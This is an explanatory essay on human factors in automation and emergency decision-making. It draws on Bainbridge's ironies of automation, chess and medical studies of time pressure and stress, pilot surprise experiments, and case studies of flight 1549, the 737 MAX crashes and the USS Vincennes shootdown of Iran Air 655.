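A supervisor can prepare for a failure only if there is some sign of it. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of gradually getting worse. She added that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

Warning sounds shortened takeover times, but Gruden and colleagues cite research in which some warning designs made drivers react sooner and drive worse. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effects of a breakdown, although they had too few experiments to rule it out.

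Liang and colleagues suggest adjusting how early the car warns each driver. The car would predict how much time the driver needs in that situation and add a margin. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm and ignore it, so the car should not warn everyone as early as possible. Liang and colleagues consider the approach promising but think it needs more research.

### Practising without the machine

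Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took back control a second faster on their second attempt than on their first. This is a large gain from a single attempt, but both attempts came in the same experiment, so the result can't show how well drivers would respond after months without practice.

For failures that leave a little time, Bainbridge recommended drilling operators in responses that stabilise the process while they work out what has happened. Fast, accurate reactions require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then employ them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators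 get the least practice at work.

### Removing the human fallback

A different response is to stop relying on people to step in when the machine fails. Bainbridge would have the system shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. When a failure allows only a few seconds to respond, as it can in some nuclear reactors, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

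Some driving researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Gruden and colleagues cite two studies that found drivers almost unable to regain stable control in some cases. The studies recommended that the car stop itself without asking the driver to take over.

Removing the human supervisor works only if the machine can reach a safe state alone. A car can often stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Removing people also removes their ability to improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists who treat variation in how people work as a defect to control, and argues that few of their own solutions, including automation, would work without that variation. Where no safe automatic stop exists, an organisation that relies on a person to take over has to pay for regular practice and warn that person early enough to understand the situation before acting.

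## Do more time and less stress improve an expert's choice?

An early warning is useful only if people use the extra time to make better decisions. Defenders of expert recognition argue that an expert's first idea is often good enough to act on, which gives some reason to doubt that more time helps. Sceptics would expect experts to benefit from checking that idea. Psychologists have tested how much choices improve with time, most thoroughly among chess players, and have separately studied how stress affects choices.

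### A model of speed and accuracy

Suppose someone watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. At each moment the dots give a small, unreliable hint. Psychologists often assume that the person keeps a running total, adding hints for "right" and subtracting hints for "left", and answers when the total has moved far enough in either direction. This is called an evidence-accumulation model.

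It has three quantities. The signal strength, v, is how fast the total moves towards the correct answer on average. The noise, s, is how much it wanders at random. The threshold, a, is how far it must move from zero before the person commits to an answer. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. A cautious person sets a high threshold. Random wandering is then less likely to carry the total to the wrong side, but the total takes longer to get there. If v and s are both 1, the formulas give these results:

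| Threshold | Error rate | Mean time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 per cent | 0.23 |
| 1 | 12 per cent | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 per cent | 1.93 |

Extra time reduces error by less and less. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 removes 15 percentage points of error and adds about half a unit of time. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes only 10 points and adds more than twice as much time.

If there is no signal, the error rate stays at 50 per cent however long the person waits. Someone with a threshold of 2 would then take 4 units of time on average to decide, about twice as long as before. An operator watching a stuck gauge is in this position, and would do better to look at another instrument.

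The model fits brief perceptual choices well, but it does not describe planning. A fire commander has to think of the options before weighing them, and work out what each would lead to. The fire also grows while he thinks. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for deciding how long a commander should wait.

### First moves and second thoughts

Chess is closer to planning, because players have to imagine the consequences of a move. A computer can also grade the moves they choose. Klein and his colleagues had found that strong players' first ideas were far better than chance. In 2012 Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues tested whether further thought improved on those first ideas. They gave players five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with their final choice.

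*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a study by Moxley and colleagues of two groups of chess players, a stronger one with an average rating of 2,194 and a weaker one with 1,836. Beginners usually score below 1,000 and grandmasters above 2,500. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move 73 per cent of the time in easy positions but only 22 per cent of the time in difficult ones. They seem to have had a fair idea of when a first thought needed checking, although the instructions gave them every reason to check.

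Players rated 2,194 are well below grandmaster level, and the very best players might gain less from extra time. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 players, including ten masters with an average rating of about 2,500. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess engine, graded the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move.

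The average grade rose from 3.05 for the fast choices to 3.36 for the slow ones. The weaker players gained from the extra time, but the masters' fast and slow choices were equally good. The masters had room to improve, since their moves earned an average of 3.75. But the study had only ten masters, who judged four positions each, and the difference between the two groups' gains from extra time narrowly missed statistical significance. Fifteen seconds may also have been enough for a master to do some calculation. The researchers chose that limit because players needed about that long to take in an unfamiliar position.

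Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players of lower average strength in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. The players' moves earned an average grade of 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, a gain about twice as large as in the original experiment. The researchers nevertheless concluded that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. They found no significant effects when they subtracted the fast moves' grades from the slow moves', which is a reason for caution. Even so, extra time probably did help players below master level, because the gain is large for an average over 92 players with four positions each, and the original experiment also found a gain.

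Both experiments suggest that extra time to think helps most in tactical positions, where the player has to find a concrete sequence of moves at once. Two of the positions were tactical, and two were strategic and called for a long-term plan. In the 2026 experiment, the average grade rose by 0.89 in the tactical positions and by 0.34 in the strategic ones. Medvegy and colleagues found a clear gain only in the tactical positions, where a single mistake can lose the game and calculating ahead can reveal it. The rescue-squad leader who imagined lifting the driver through the roof was also checking a concrete sequence of steps, which took him only a few seconds.

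### Grandmasters with less time

Tests with positions on paper give only limited evidence of how the best players cope in a real game. Vidulich and Tsang studied 20 grandmasters who played in both a normal tournament and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. The normal games allowed an average of about three minutes per move, and the blitz games about 7.5 seconds. The researchers matched 104 pairs of games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program could find one even slightly better, and measured the difference in pawns.

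| | Normal games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were blunders | 20 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Average size of a blunder | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss per move | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

Eighteen of the 20 grandmasters lost more per move in the blitz games than in the normal games. In the normal games, winners lost 0.15 pawns per move and losers lost 0.39. A grandmaster's extra loss at blitz speed was about three-quarters of that difference.

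Some earlier studies suggested that masters play almost as well under time pressure. One, by Calderwood and colleagues, compared three masters with three weaker players and found that only the weaker players got worse in blitz games. However, the expert who graded their moves could not tell the two groups apart even in the slow games, which the masters should have won almost every time. Burns found that players' results in blitz tournaments accounted for between 64 and 81 per cent of the variation in their ratings from slower games, and concluded that differences in skill depend mostly on fast recognition.

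Burns may be right that quick recognition explains most of the difference between strong and weak players, but that doesn't mean experts can do without slower thought. Deliberation can make both players better, and if both play worse at speed, the stronger one will still usually win. In an emergency, the quality of the decision matters more than who would have made a better one, because time pressure on a commander doesn't make a fire easier to fight.

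Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches played by seven champions. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received more time. The champions averaged over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their errors increased as the deadline approached and fell sharply in the five moves after it, when the champions slowed down again. Games that ended before move 41 may account for some of this drop, but the shortage of time is the most natural explanation.

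Moves that took less than a minute were normally better than slower ones, but just before the deadline they were worse. Quick moves also contained more serious errors when the player had five minutes or less left. Apparently, the champions could tell which positions needed little thought and moved quickly in those, until the clock forced them to move quickly in the others too. An observer who sees an expert decide fast therefore cannot tell whether the expert has recognised the answer or run out of time. A chess player may also have worked out the move earlier, during the opponent's turn.

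### Why slow decisions can look worse

A much larger study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), seems to suggest the opposite. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 chess games between professionals rated at least 2,500, excluding each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance that it was the move a chess engine rated best. The study has since appeared in *PNAS*. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents the finding as cause and effect.

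That headline overstates the evidence, because the players chose how long to think and spent longer on harder positions. Slow moves can therefore look worse than quick ones even when extra time helps. Suppose a player finds the best move in 80 per cent of easy positions after one minute and 85 per cent after five. In hard positions, she finds it 30 per cent of the time after one minute and 45 per cent after five. If 90 of her 100 quick moves are in easy positions and 90 of her 100 slow moves are in hard ones, she will find the best move 75 per cent of the time when she is quick but only 49 per cent when she is slow.

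The accumulation model produces the same pattern. With a threshold of 2 and a signal strength of 1, a person takes an average of 1.93 units of time to decide and errs 2 per cent of the time. If the signal is a quarter as strong, the same person takes an average of 3.7 units and errs 27 per cent of the time. The slower decisions are less accurate because the evidence is weaker, and cutting them short would cause more errors.

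In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) found that chess players as a group judged complex positions less accurately than simple ones after seeing them only briefly. The 63 players ranged from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. Better players judged more accurately, and skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error.

Sunde and colleagues tried to remove this problem by allowing for the time left on the clock, how much searching the engine needed to do, and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. The fall then shrank to about 1.6 percentage points per minute. But two positions that need the same amount of computer search may not be equally hard for a player, because she may have studied games much like one of them and not the other. Sunde suggests that players who think for longer may find the position harder. He also believes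 that people who fail to grasp a situation quickly have trouble working it out afterwards. That may be true, but the figures would look much the same if the extra thinking had helped players in positions they found hard.

Another result from the same study supports giving people more time. When Sunde and colleagues compared moves on which players had spent equally long, those with more time left on the clock were slightly more likely to find the best move, by about 0.6 percentage points for an extra ten minutes. The researchers suggest that players with time to spare may feel less stress or have less on their minds.

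The answer also depends on how researchers measure a bad decision. Sunde and colleagues found that long thinking went with especially poor results in complex positions when they measured only whether the player found the best move. That pattern did not hold when they measured how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. In the championship matches, Vidulich and Tsang found that slower moves were more often errors, but the errors were smaller. A player who thinks for ten minutes may still miss the best move but avoid a disastrous one, which often matters more in an emergency.

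### Knowing when to think

If extra time helps in some positions and not in others, an expert needs to know which are which. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for this ability in over 12 million online games. To estimate how much a player could gain from thinking in each position, they compared the moves a chess engine chose after looking one move ahead and 15 moves ahead. The gain was larger where the deeper search found a much better move. Players thought longer in those positions, and stronger players matched their time more closely to the gain.

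Russek and colleagues point out that people could do this by following a rule of thumb, without calculating the value of thinking. For example, a commander might learn to pause whenever something does not fit.

Players also spend time where they have little to gain. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), which examines fast online games between players rated 2,000 or higher, average thinking time generally falls as the best move becomes more clearly superior. It is longest when the best move is ahead by only about a tenth of a pawn, so choosing the second-best move would make almost no difference. Klein's advice not to agonise over near-ties would save time here, but a player may need time to see that two moves are nearly equal.

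### Doctors working against the clock

Doctors, unlike chess players, often have to decide from incomplete information. Experiments on whether they do worse when they hurry have produced conflicting results.

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, gave 20 written cases to 204 second-year residents in Canada (qualified doctors still in specialist training). The researchers asked one group to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took an average of 69 seconds per case and the careful group 89, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 44.5 and 45 per cent. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took about 17 seconds longer than correct ones, much as slow chess moves are more often wrong.

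The two groups took part in different years, so they may have differed in other ways. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) avoided that weakness by assigning the instructions at random, and it included 46 experienced emergency physicians as well as 152 residents. Again, doctors told to hurry were faster but no less accurate. The experienced physicians were quicker than the residents and were right in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the residents.

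ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) found in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* that doctors made 37 per cent more errors under time pressure. They randomly divided 42 medical residents in Saudi Arabia into two groups and gave them eight written cases to diagnose. One group kept receiving messages that they were behind schedule, and spent 96 seconds on each case, compared with 152 in the other group.

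The amount of time lost may explain part of the disagreement. The Canadian doctors who hurried spent about 20 seconds less per case, while those in Saudi Arabia spent nearly a minute less. The messages themselves may also have harmed the Saudi doctors' performance, since similar ones caused stress in the route-planning experiment. A doctor who keeps reading that she is late may be distracted by worry, so the Saudi experiment cannot separate the effect of having less time from the effect of feeling rushed.

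The difficulty of the cases probably matters too. In *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte found that structured reflection helped residents with complex cases but not with simple ones. In the chess experiments, too, second thoughts were most useful in difficult positions. All four medical experiments used written cases in which someone had already examined the patient. A hurried doctor at the bedside might also skip a question or a test, which these experiments could not detect.

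### What stress does to a choice

Stress can make people decide too early even when they have plenty of time. Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through them in a less orderly way. How students searched was related to how often they answered correctly. It made no difference whether the threatened students believed they could control the threat.

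Failing to look at every option may hurt an expert less if he would have taken the first workable one anyway. It does more harm when his first idea is wrong and he has to find another, or when the choice requires comparing options. In those cases he can't rely on recognition, and stress may weaken the deliberation he needs instead.

Stress can also narrow attention. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure*, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, though the pressure never changed. The participants did a visual task in front of them while watching for a light at the edge of their vision. They did the main task as well as people outside the chamber but missed the light more often. At a fire, people could miss important cues in the same way, like the heat and quiet that warned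 the captain in the burning house.

Reviews that combine many experiments have found that stress has modest effects on average. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with about 2,500 participants. Stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. It impaired cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking, by about 0.3 standard deviations. An average person under stress would do worse than about 58 per cent of unstressed people on a test of working memory and about 62 per cent on one of flexibility. If stress had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

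The operators at Three Mile Island needed flexibility when none of their procedures fitted. An average loss of flexibility of 0.3 standard deviations under stress would not explain why they kept searching for a procedure that did fit, but it suggests that stress makes it harder to give up a familiar approach.

Starcke and Brand (2016), in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that stress also made people slightly more inclined to take risks and pursue rewards, by about 0.17 standard deviations overall. The effect appeared in tasks where taking more risks led to worse results, and was practically absent in the others.

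The stress in most of these experiments was mild compared with that of an emergency. The mock job interview that Doroc and colleagues used is typical. Participants knew that they were safe and that nobody would die if they chose badly, and no ethics committee would let researchers make them believe otherwise. The averages may therefore understate the effect of stress on someone in real danger. But they may also overstate its effect on experts, because most participants were doing unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced officer may find a fire less threatening than a student would. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more.

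*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to real work, in which LeBlanc and colleagues had paramedics treat a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed actions on the researchers' checklist, but they communicated less well, remembered less of the case afterwards and received lower overall performance ratings. Hou and colleagues heard similar accounts of tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training" when they interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians in the United States.

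This gives some support to deciding in advance, because it suggests that drills, including stress exposure training, can protect the actions they cover. It also exposes a weakness in relying on drills. If a paramedic gives the right drug but does not tell her partner, he may give it again. Hospital staff also depend on what she remembers about the patient's condition and treatment. A checklist that records only whether she carried out each action would miss failures of communication and memory.

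Stress does not always impair performance. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work by LeBlanc's team which suggests that stress may sharpen people's attention and help them act if they think they have the resources to meet the demand. Otherwise, their working memory and recall tend to suffer, and they organise the work less well. More time could therefore also help by making the same emergency less likely to seem unmanageable.

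## Does skill hold when the event is new or misread?

In an emergency, people may have to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is before they can decide what to do. Even a prepared procedure is useless until somebody recognises that it applies. Klein's model predicts that experienced people will notice when a situation stops making sense and try to diagnose it, while sceptics expect them to stick with a familiar interpretation for too long. Flight simulators offer some of the best tests, because researchers can stage the same failure with and without warning.

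### Emergencies without warning

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on in-flight emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised in training. When the circumstances of the same emergencies differed from the usual drill, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

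Casner blamed the drills, in which people know exactly what is coming and when. Geven added that drills don't give people practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. A pilot can therefore know a recovery procedure by heart but have almost no experience of deciding that he needs it. However, the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to handle, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of surprise and difficulty. Casner's team also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

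Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tried to fill these gaps in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They taught 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, the standard recovery from a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to push the nose down, which can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling. The pilots each practised on eight upsets in a moving simulator and repeated the last one until they could push down fast and hard enough.

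Each pilot then flew one further stall scenario twice. A sudden tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator, without his knowledge, adjusted the controls to raise the nose. One time, the researchers had told him that the aircraft would stall when he reached a landmark. The other time, they had told him that the stall exercises were over and that he would now judge illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, so that he was looking away from his instruments. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and half had the surprise first.

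| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough and did not pull up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

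Fourteen of the 20 pilots followed the procedure less well when surprised than when warned, and none followed it better. They had practised the recovery minutes earlier, so they can hardly have forgotten it. Landman and colleagues explain that people interpret what they perceive within a frame, a working idea of what is going on. If events contradict the frame, people have to find another before the right procedure comes to mind. One pilot said that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

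The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise stall and 1.4 in the expected one, but their anxiety barely differed (4.1 and 3.3). Surprise can apparently disrupt a skilled response without adding much stress. The laboratory studies of stress could not have shown this.

However, all 20 pilots recovered safely both times. The table mostly shows departures from a written procedure, and the extra height they lost was small. Some of the delay came from pilots looking at the sickness scale, just as a real distraction would delay them. Many pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so the brief training had not made them fully proficient. The researchers accept that more thorough training might have protected them. The experiment shows that surprise makes a newly refreshed skill slower and less orderly.

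A sudden fright may do more damage. Research published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes startled pilots dropping well-learned procedures and doing the first thing that comes to mind. Klein defends first ideas on the assumption that they come from recognising the situation, and a startled person may not have recognised it yet. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, a researcher named Gillen cites work by others suggesting that thinking can stay impaired for up to 30 seconds after a strong startle. Some emergencies are over in less than 30 seconds.

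### Both engines lost over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The Airbus A320 came down on the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had about three and a half minutes between the bird strike and landing on the water, and everyone survived.

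Few airline pilots ever lose both engines, and the checklist for it was written for a failure at high altitude, where a crew has time to try restarting them. Sullenberger's aircraft was too low for that checklist to fit, and he had to judge for himself whether it could glide to a runway. He decided that it could not.

Investigators later recreated the flight in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. CBS News' *NTSB* reports that an immediate turn back to LaGuardia would have succeeded, but only just. A pilot would have needed a few seconds to assess the situation, and by then the airport was out of reach. The investigators thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to turn back before taking in what had happened, according to Financial Advisor's *Crash Investigators Pan Their Casting as Villains in Sully*.

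In one computer reconstruction, Sullenberger had to turn back within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike to reach a runway. The pilots in the surprise-stall experiment needed four seconds just to make their first response to something they had practised that day. Sullenberger had to notice the loss of thrust, establish that it affected both engines, consider whether they would restart and estimate how far he could glide. If he had turned back too late and fallen short, he would have crashed in a dense city. The investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that ditching gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

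This verdict matters more than the happy outcome because it rests on the options Sullenberger had at the time. The simulator results would count against him only if we judged him by what a pilot could have done knowing the answer in advance. But his success is only one case, and it had unusual advantages. The crew saw the birds, and losing thrust in both engines at once left little doubt about the cause. Pilots also judge a descent towards a landing place on every flight, though seldom without engine power. His skill probably carried over because the cues were familiar, even though the event was new.

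### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced a fault that was much harder to recognise. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It wrongly did so off Indonesia in October 2018 and again in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard.

When Boeing assessed the risk of such a malfunction, it counted on the pilots to stop it. Engineers assumed that a crew would easily recognise it as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the control that holds the nose up or down keeps moving by itself, and would respond as they would to that fault. The magazine Flying reports that Boeing left out specific training on MCAS because of this assumption.

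The Ethiopian aircraft's nose went down repeatedly while alarms shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019). The crew had to decide which warnings indicated the real problem and which were side effects. A fault that stops and starts may also look less like a runaway than a continuous one.

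The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), while the countries where the crashes happened were still investigating. It concluded that the crews had not responded as the safety assessments assumed. In a passage quoted by Aerospace America, it found that multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload and that the combination of alerts had not prompted the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that there was a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced.

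The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shared the responsibility. In its guidance, the FAA allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but, as the NTSB noted, did not clearly tell them to consider several alerts going off together. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the full set of alarms. Testing one fault alone leaves out most of the work of diagnosis, because the pilot doesn't have to decide which of several alerts to believe.

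Test results also depend on who takes the test. The Daily Herald's *Safety board* describes a suggestion that certification tests should include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. In an A320 simulator experiment with 16 pilots, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, while airline pilots took 43. A system designed around the test pilots' average would give the average airline pilot about half the time needed to react.

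These crashes don't show that the pilots lacked skill. They resemble Casner's 747 pilots, who performed perfectly until a familiar emergency appeared in an unfamiliar form. A crew can learn the response to runaway trim and still not use it if nothing indicates that they have runaway trim.

### The shootdown of Iran Air flight 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did settle on a diagnosis, but it was wrong. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was patrolling near the Strait of Hormuz with another warship, the Elmer Montgomery. According to the Navy inquiry, as retold in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats speeding towards a Pakistani merchant vessel. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to observe them. When the Iranian crews turned their guns on the helicopter, the Vincennes opened fire.

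Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas a few minutes later, at 9:47 ship's time (10:17 in Iran), and flew for about seven minutes. For 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the ship's command centre worked frantically to sink the gunboats while another dealt with the aircraft.

Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the ship's recorders showed an ordinary departure, with the aircraft keeping a nearly constant heading, climbing steadily and gradually gaining speed. Its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, sent the same civilian code throughout. But almost from the first contact, people in the command centre reported a different code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recorders picked up no such signal from the airliner.

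As the aircraft came closer, the captain, Will Rogers, had to decide whether it was attacking his ship. He ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Seconds before the launch, the crew of another American warship, the USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first official account of the shootdown, presumably based on the ship's reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry.

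| | First official account | Navy inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Flight path | Outside the usual air corridor | Within the corridor |

Every error made the airliner look more like an attacker. People who were merely careless or overloaded would probably have made some errors in the other direction, such as reporting that the aircraft was slower or higher than it was.

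### Why the crew saw a fighter

The pattern of errors is the best evidence that expectation misled the crew. They were already fighting Iranian forces when an aircraft approached from Iran, and someone reported a code that belonged to a fighter. After that, they interpreted everything else on the assumption that the aircraft was a fighter. An operator who expects an attack may take an ambiguous reading as confirmation, and the next person then treats his report as evidence. This is still a reconstruction, because nobody can test what the crew would have done without the first false report. Selective reporting in the first official account may also exaggerate the pattern.

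Investigators and officials put more weight on stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relays a New York Times report that investigators traced the error to the psychological stress of being in combat for the first time. Crowe likewise told reporters that the captain and crew had acted under severe stress. This is plausible, since laboratory studies have found that stress can narrow attention and make people less flexible. Stress probably made a false expectation harder to correct, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes all pointed to a fighter.

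The crew of the Sides looked at the same aircraft and judged it correctly, but they were not in the gunfight. They had less reason to expect an attack and less cause for stress, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It does show that the airliner's behaviour did not force anyone to mistake it for a fighter.

The ship's displays may also help explain the error. Navy leaders feared that the inquiry would blame the Aegis system, but Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that the leaked findings blamed sailors who misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain. The findings rule out a radar malfunction, but not a poorly designed display. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing, yet display operators said it was diving. Critics point out that the main screens did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had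 to compare successive altitude readings. Displaying the word "climbing" might have corrected the mistake, although operators who misreported a code might have misread that too.

The captain's defenders say that he made a reasonable choice from false reports. If a fighter had been diving at his ship, his crew could have died while he waited for certainty. Crowe said that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* adds that the inquiry faulted Lieutenant Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an order to withdraw an administrative censure.

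This defence has some merit, but it came from an institution judging its own conduct. It also depends on where the burden of proof lay. By Crowe's account, the captain wanted evidence that the aircraft was harmless and treated it as hostile when none arrived. A civilian airliner could hardly have met that standard. He might also have asked another ship, the Sides, which had the correct information, though he had very little time and no obvious reason to doubt several of his own people at once.

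These explanations mostly concern different people. Expectation, stress and the displays help explain why the operators gave false reports, while the defence of the captain concerns what he did after receiving them. Expectation seems the most important because it accounts for the direction of the errors. The case is a problem for defenders of recognition, because officers on these cruisers mainly relied on it in the real incidents that Klein's team studied, and it works as quickly on a false report as on a true one. The case is equally a problem for anyone who hopes a second person will catch the first one's mistake, since several people on the Vincennes agreed and were all wrong.

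### Noticing a problem and diagnosing it

A person can notice that a situation is abnormal just by seeing that it violates an expectation. Diagnosing it also requires picking the right explanation from several that might fit. The captain in the burning house noticed that something was wrong but did not work out what it was.

Kahneman and Klein describe physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the true diagnosis. Noticing this gives them a reason to stop relying on recognition, but the search may still take a long time.

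Pilots who abandon a take-off often misidentify the problem that prompted them to stop. Boeing engineers analysed 69 rejected take-offs from an NTSB study, and Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that crews had misinterpreted the cause in about 54 per cent of them. This probably overstates the error rate, because the NTSB study covered only aircraft that ran off the end of the runway after a high-speed rejection. It left out crews who identified the problem correctly and stopped in time, as well as those who misread it but still stopped in time. The figure is still good evidence that people can react to a real problem while misunderstanding what it is.

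Unreliable airspeed causes similar trouble. When the sensors fail, a pilot may see at once that the readings make no sense but still have to work out which instruments to believe. Airlines and the FAA have developed training for this fault, there are many checklists for it, and some newer aircraft can detect it. *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, which draws on NASA research, reports that highly skilled and trained pilots can still be confused.

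The accidents differ according to which of these tasks was hard.

| Event | Did people notice something was wrong? | Did they identify it correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Burning house | Yes, from the heat and quiet | No, but the captain withdrew his crew |
| Flight 1549 | Yes, almost at once | Yes, because the cause was plain |
| 737 MAX | Yes, amid many alarms | Not in time to save the aircraft |
| USS Vincennes | They noticed a threat that did not exist | No |

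People are fairly good at noticing a mismatch between events and their expectations when it is large and they have a clear idea of what should happen. They are much less likely to notice a misreading that fits what they expect. The crew of the Vincennes did not sense a problem with their picture of the situation, because each false report made it more coherent. The fire officers Klein's team interviewed also seldom reassessed a situation because of a mismatch.

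Diagnosis was the weaker skill in most of these cases. The crew of flight 1549 quickly diagnosed their problem, which one visible event fully explained. People were slow or wrong when they had to separate a cause from its side effects, or when the facts they received had already been interpreted by others. Long flying experience does not remove this difficulty, because pilots have few chances to learn what a rare fault looks like.

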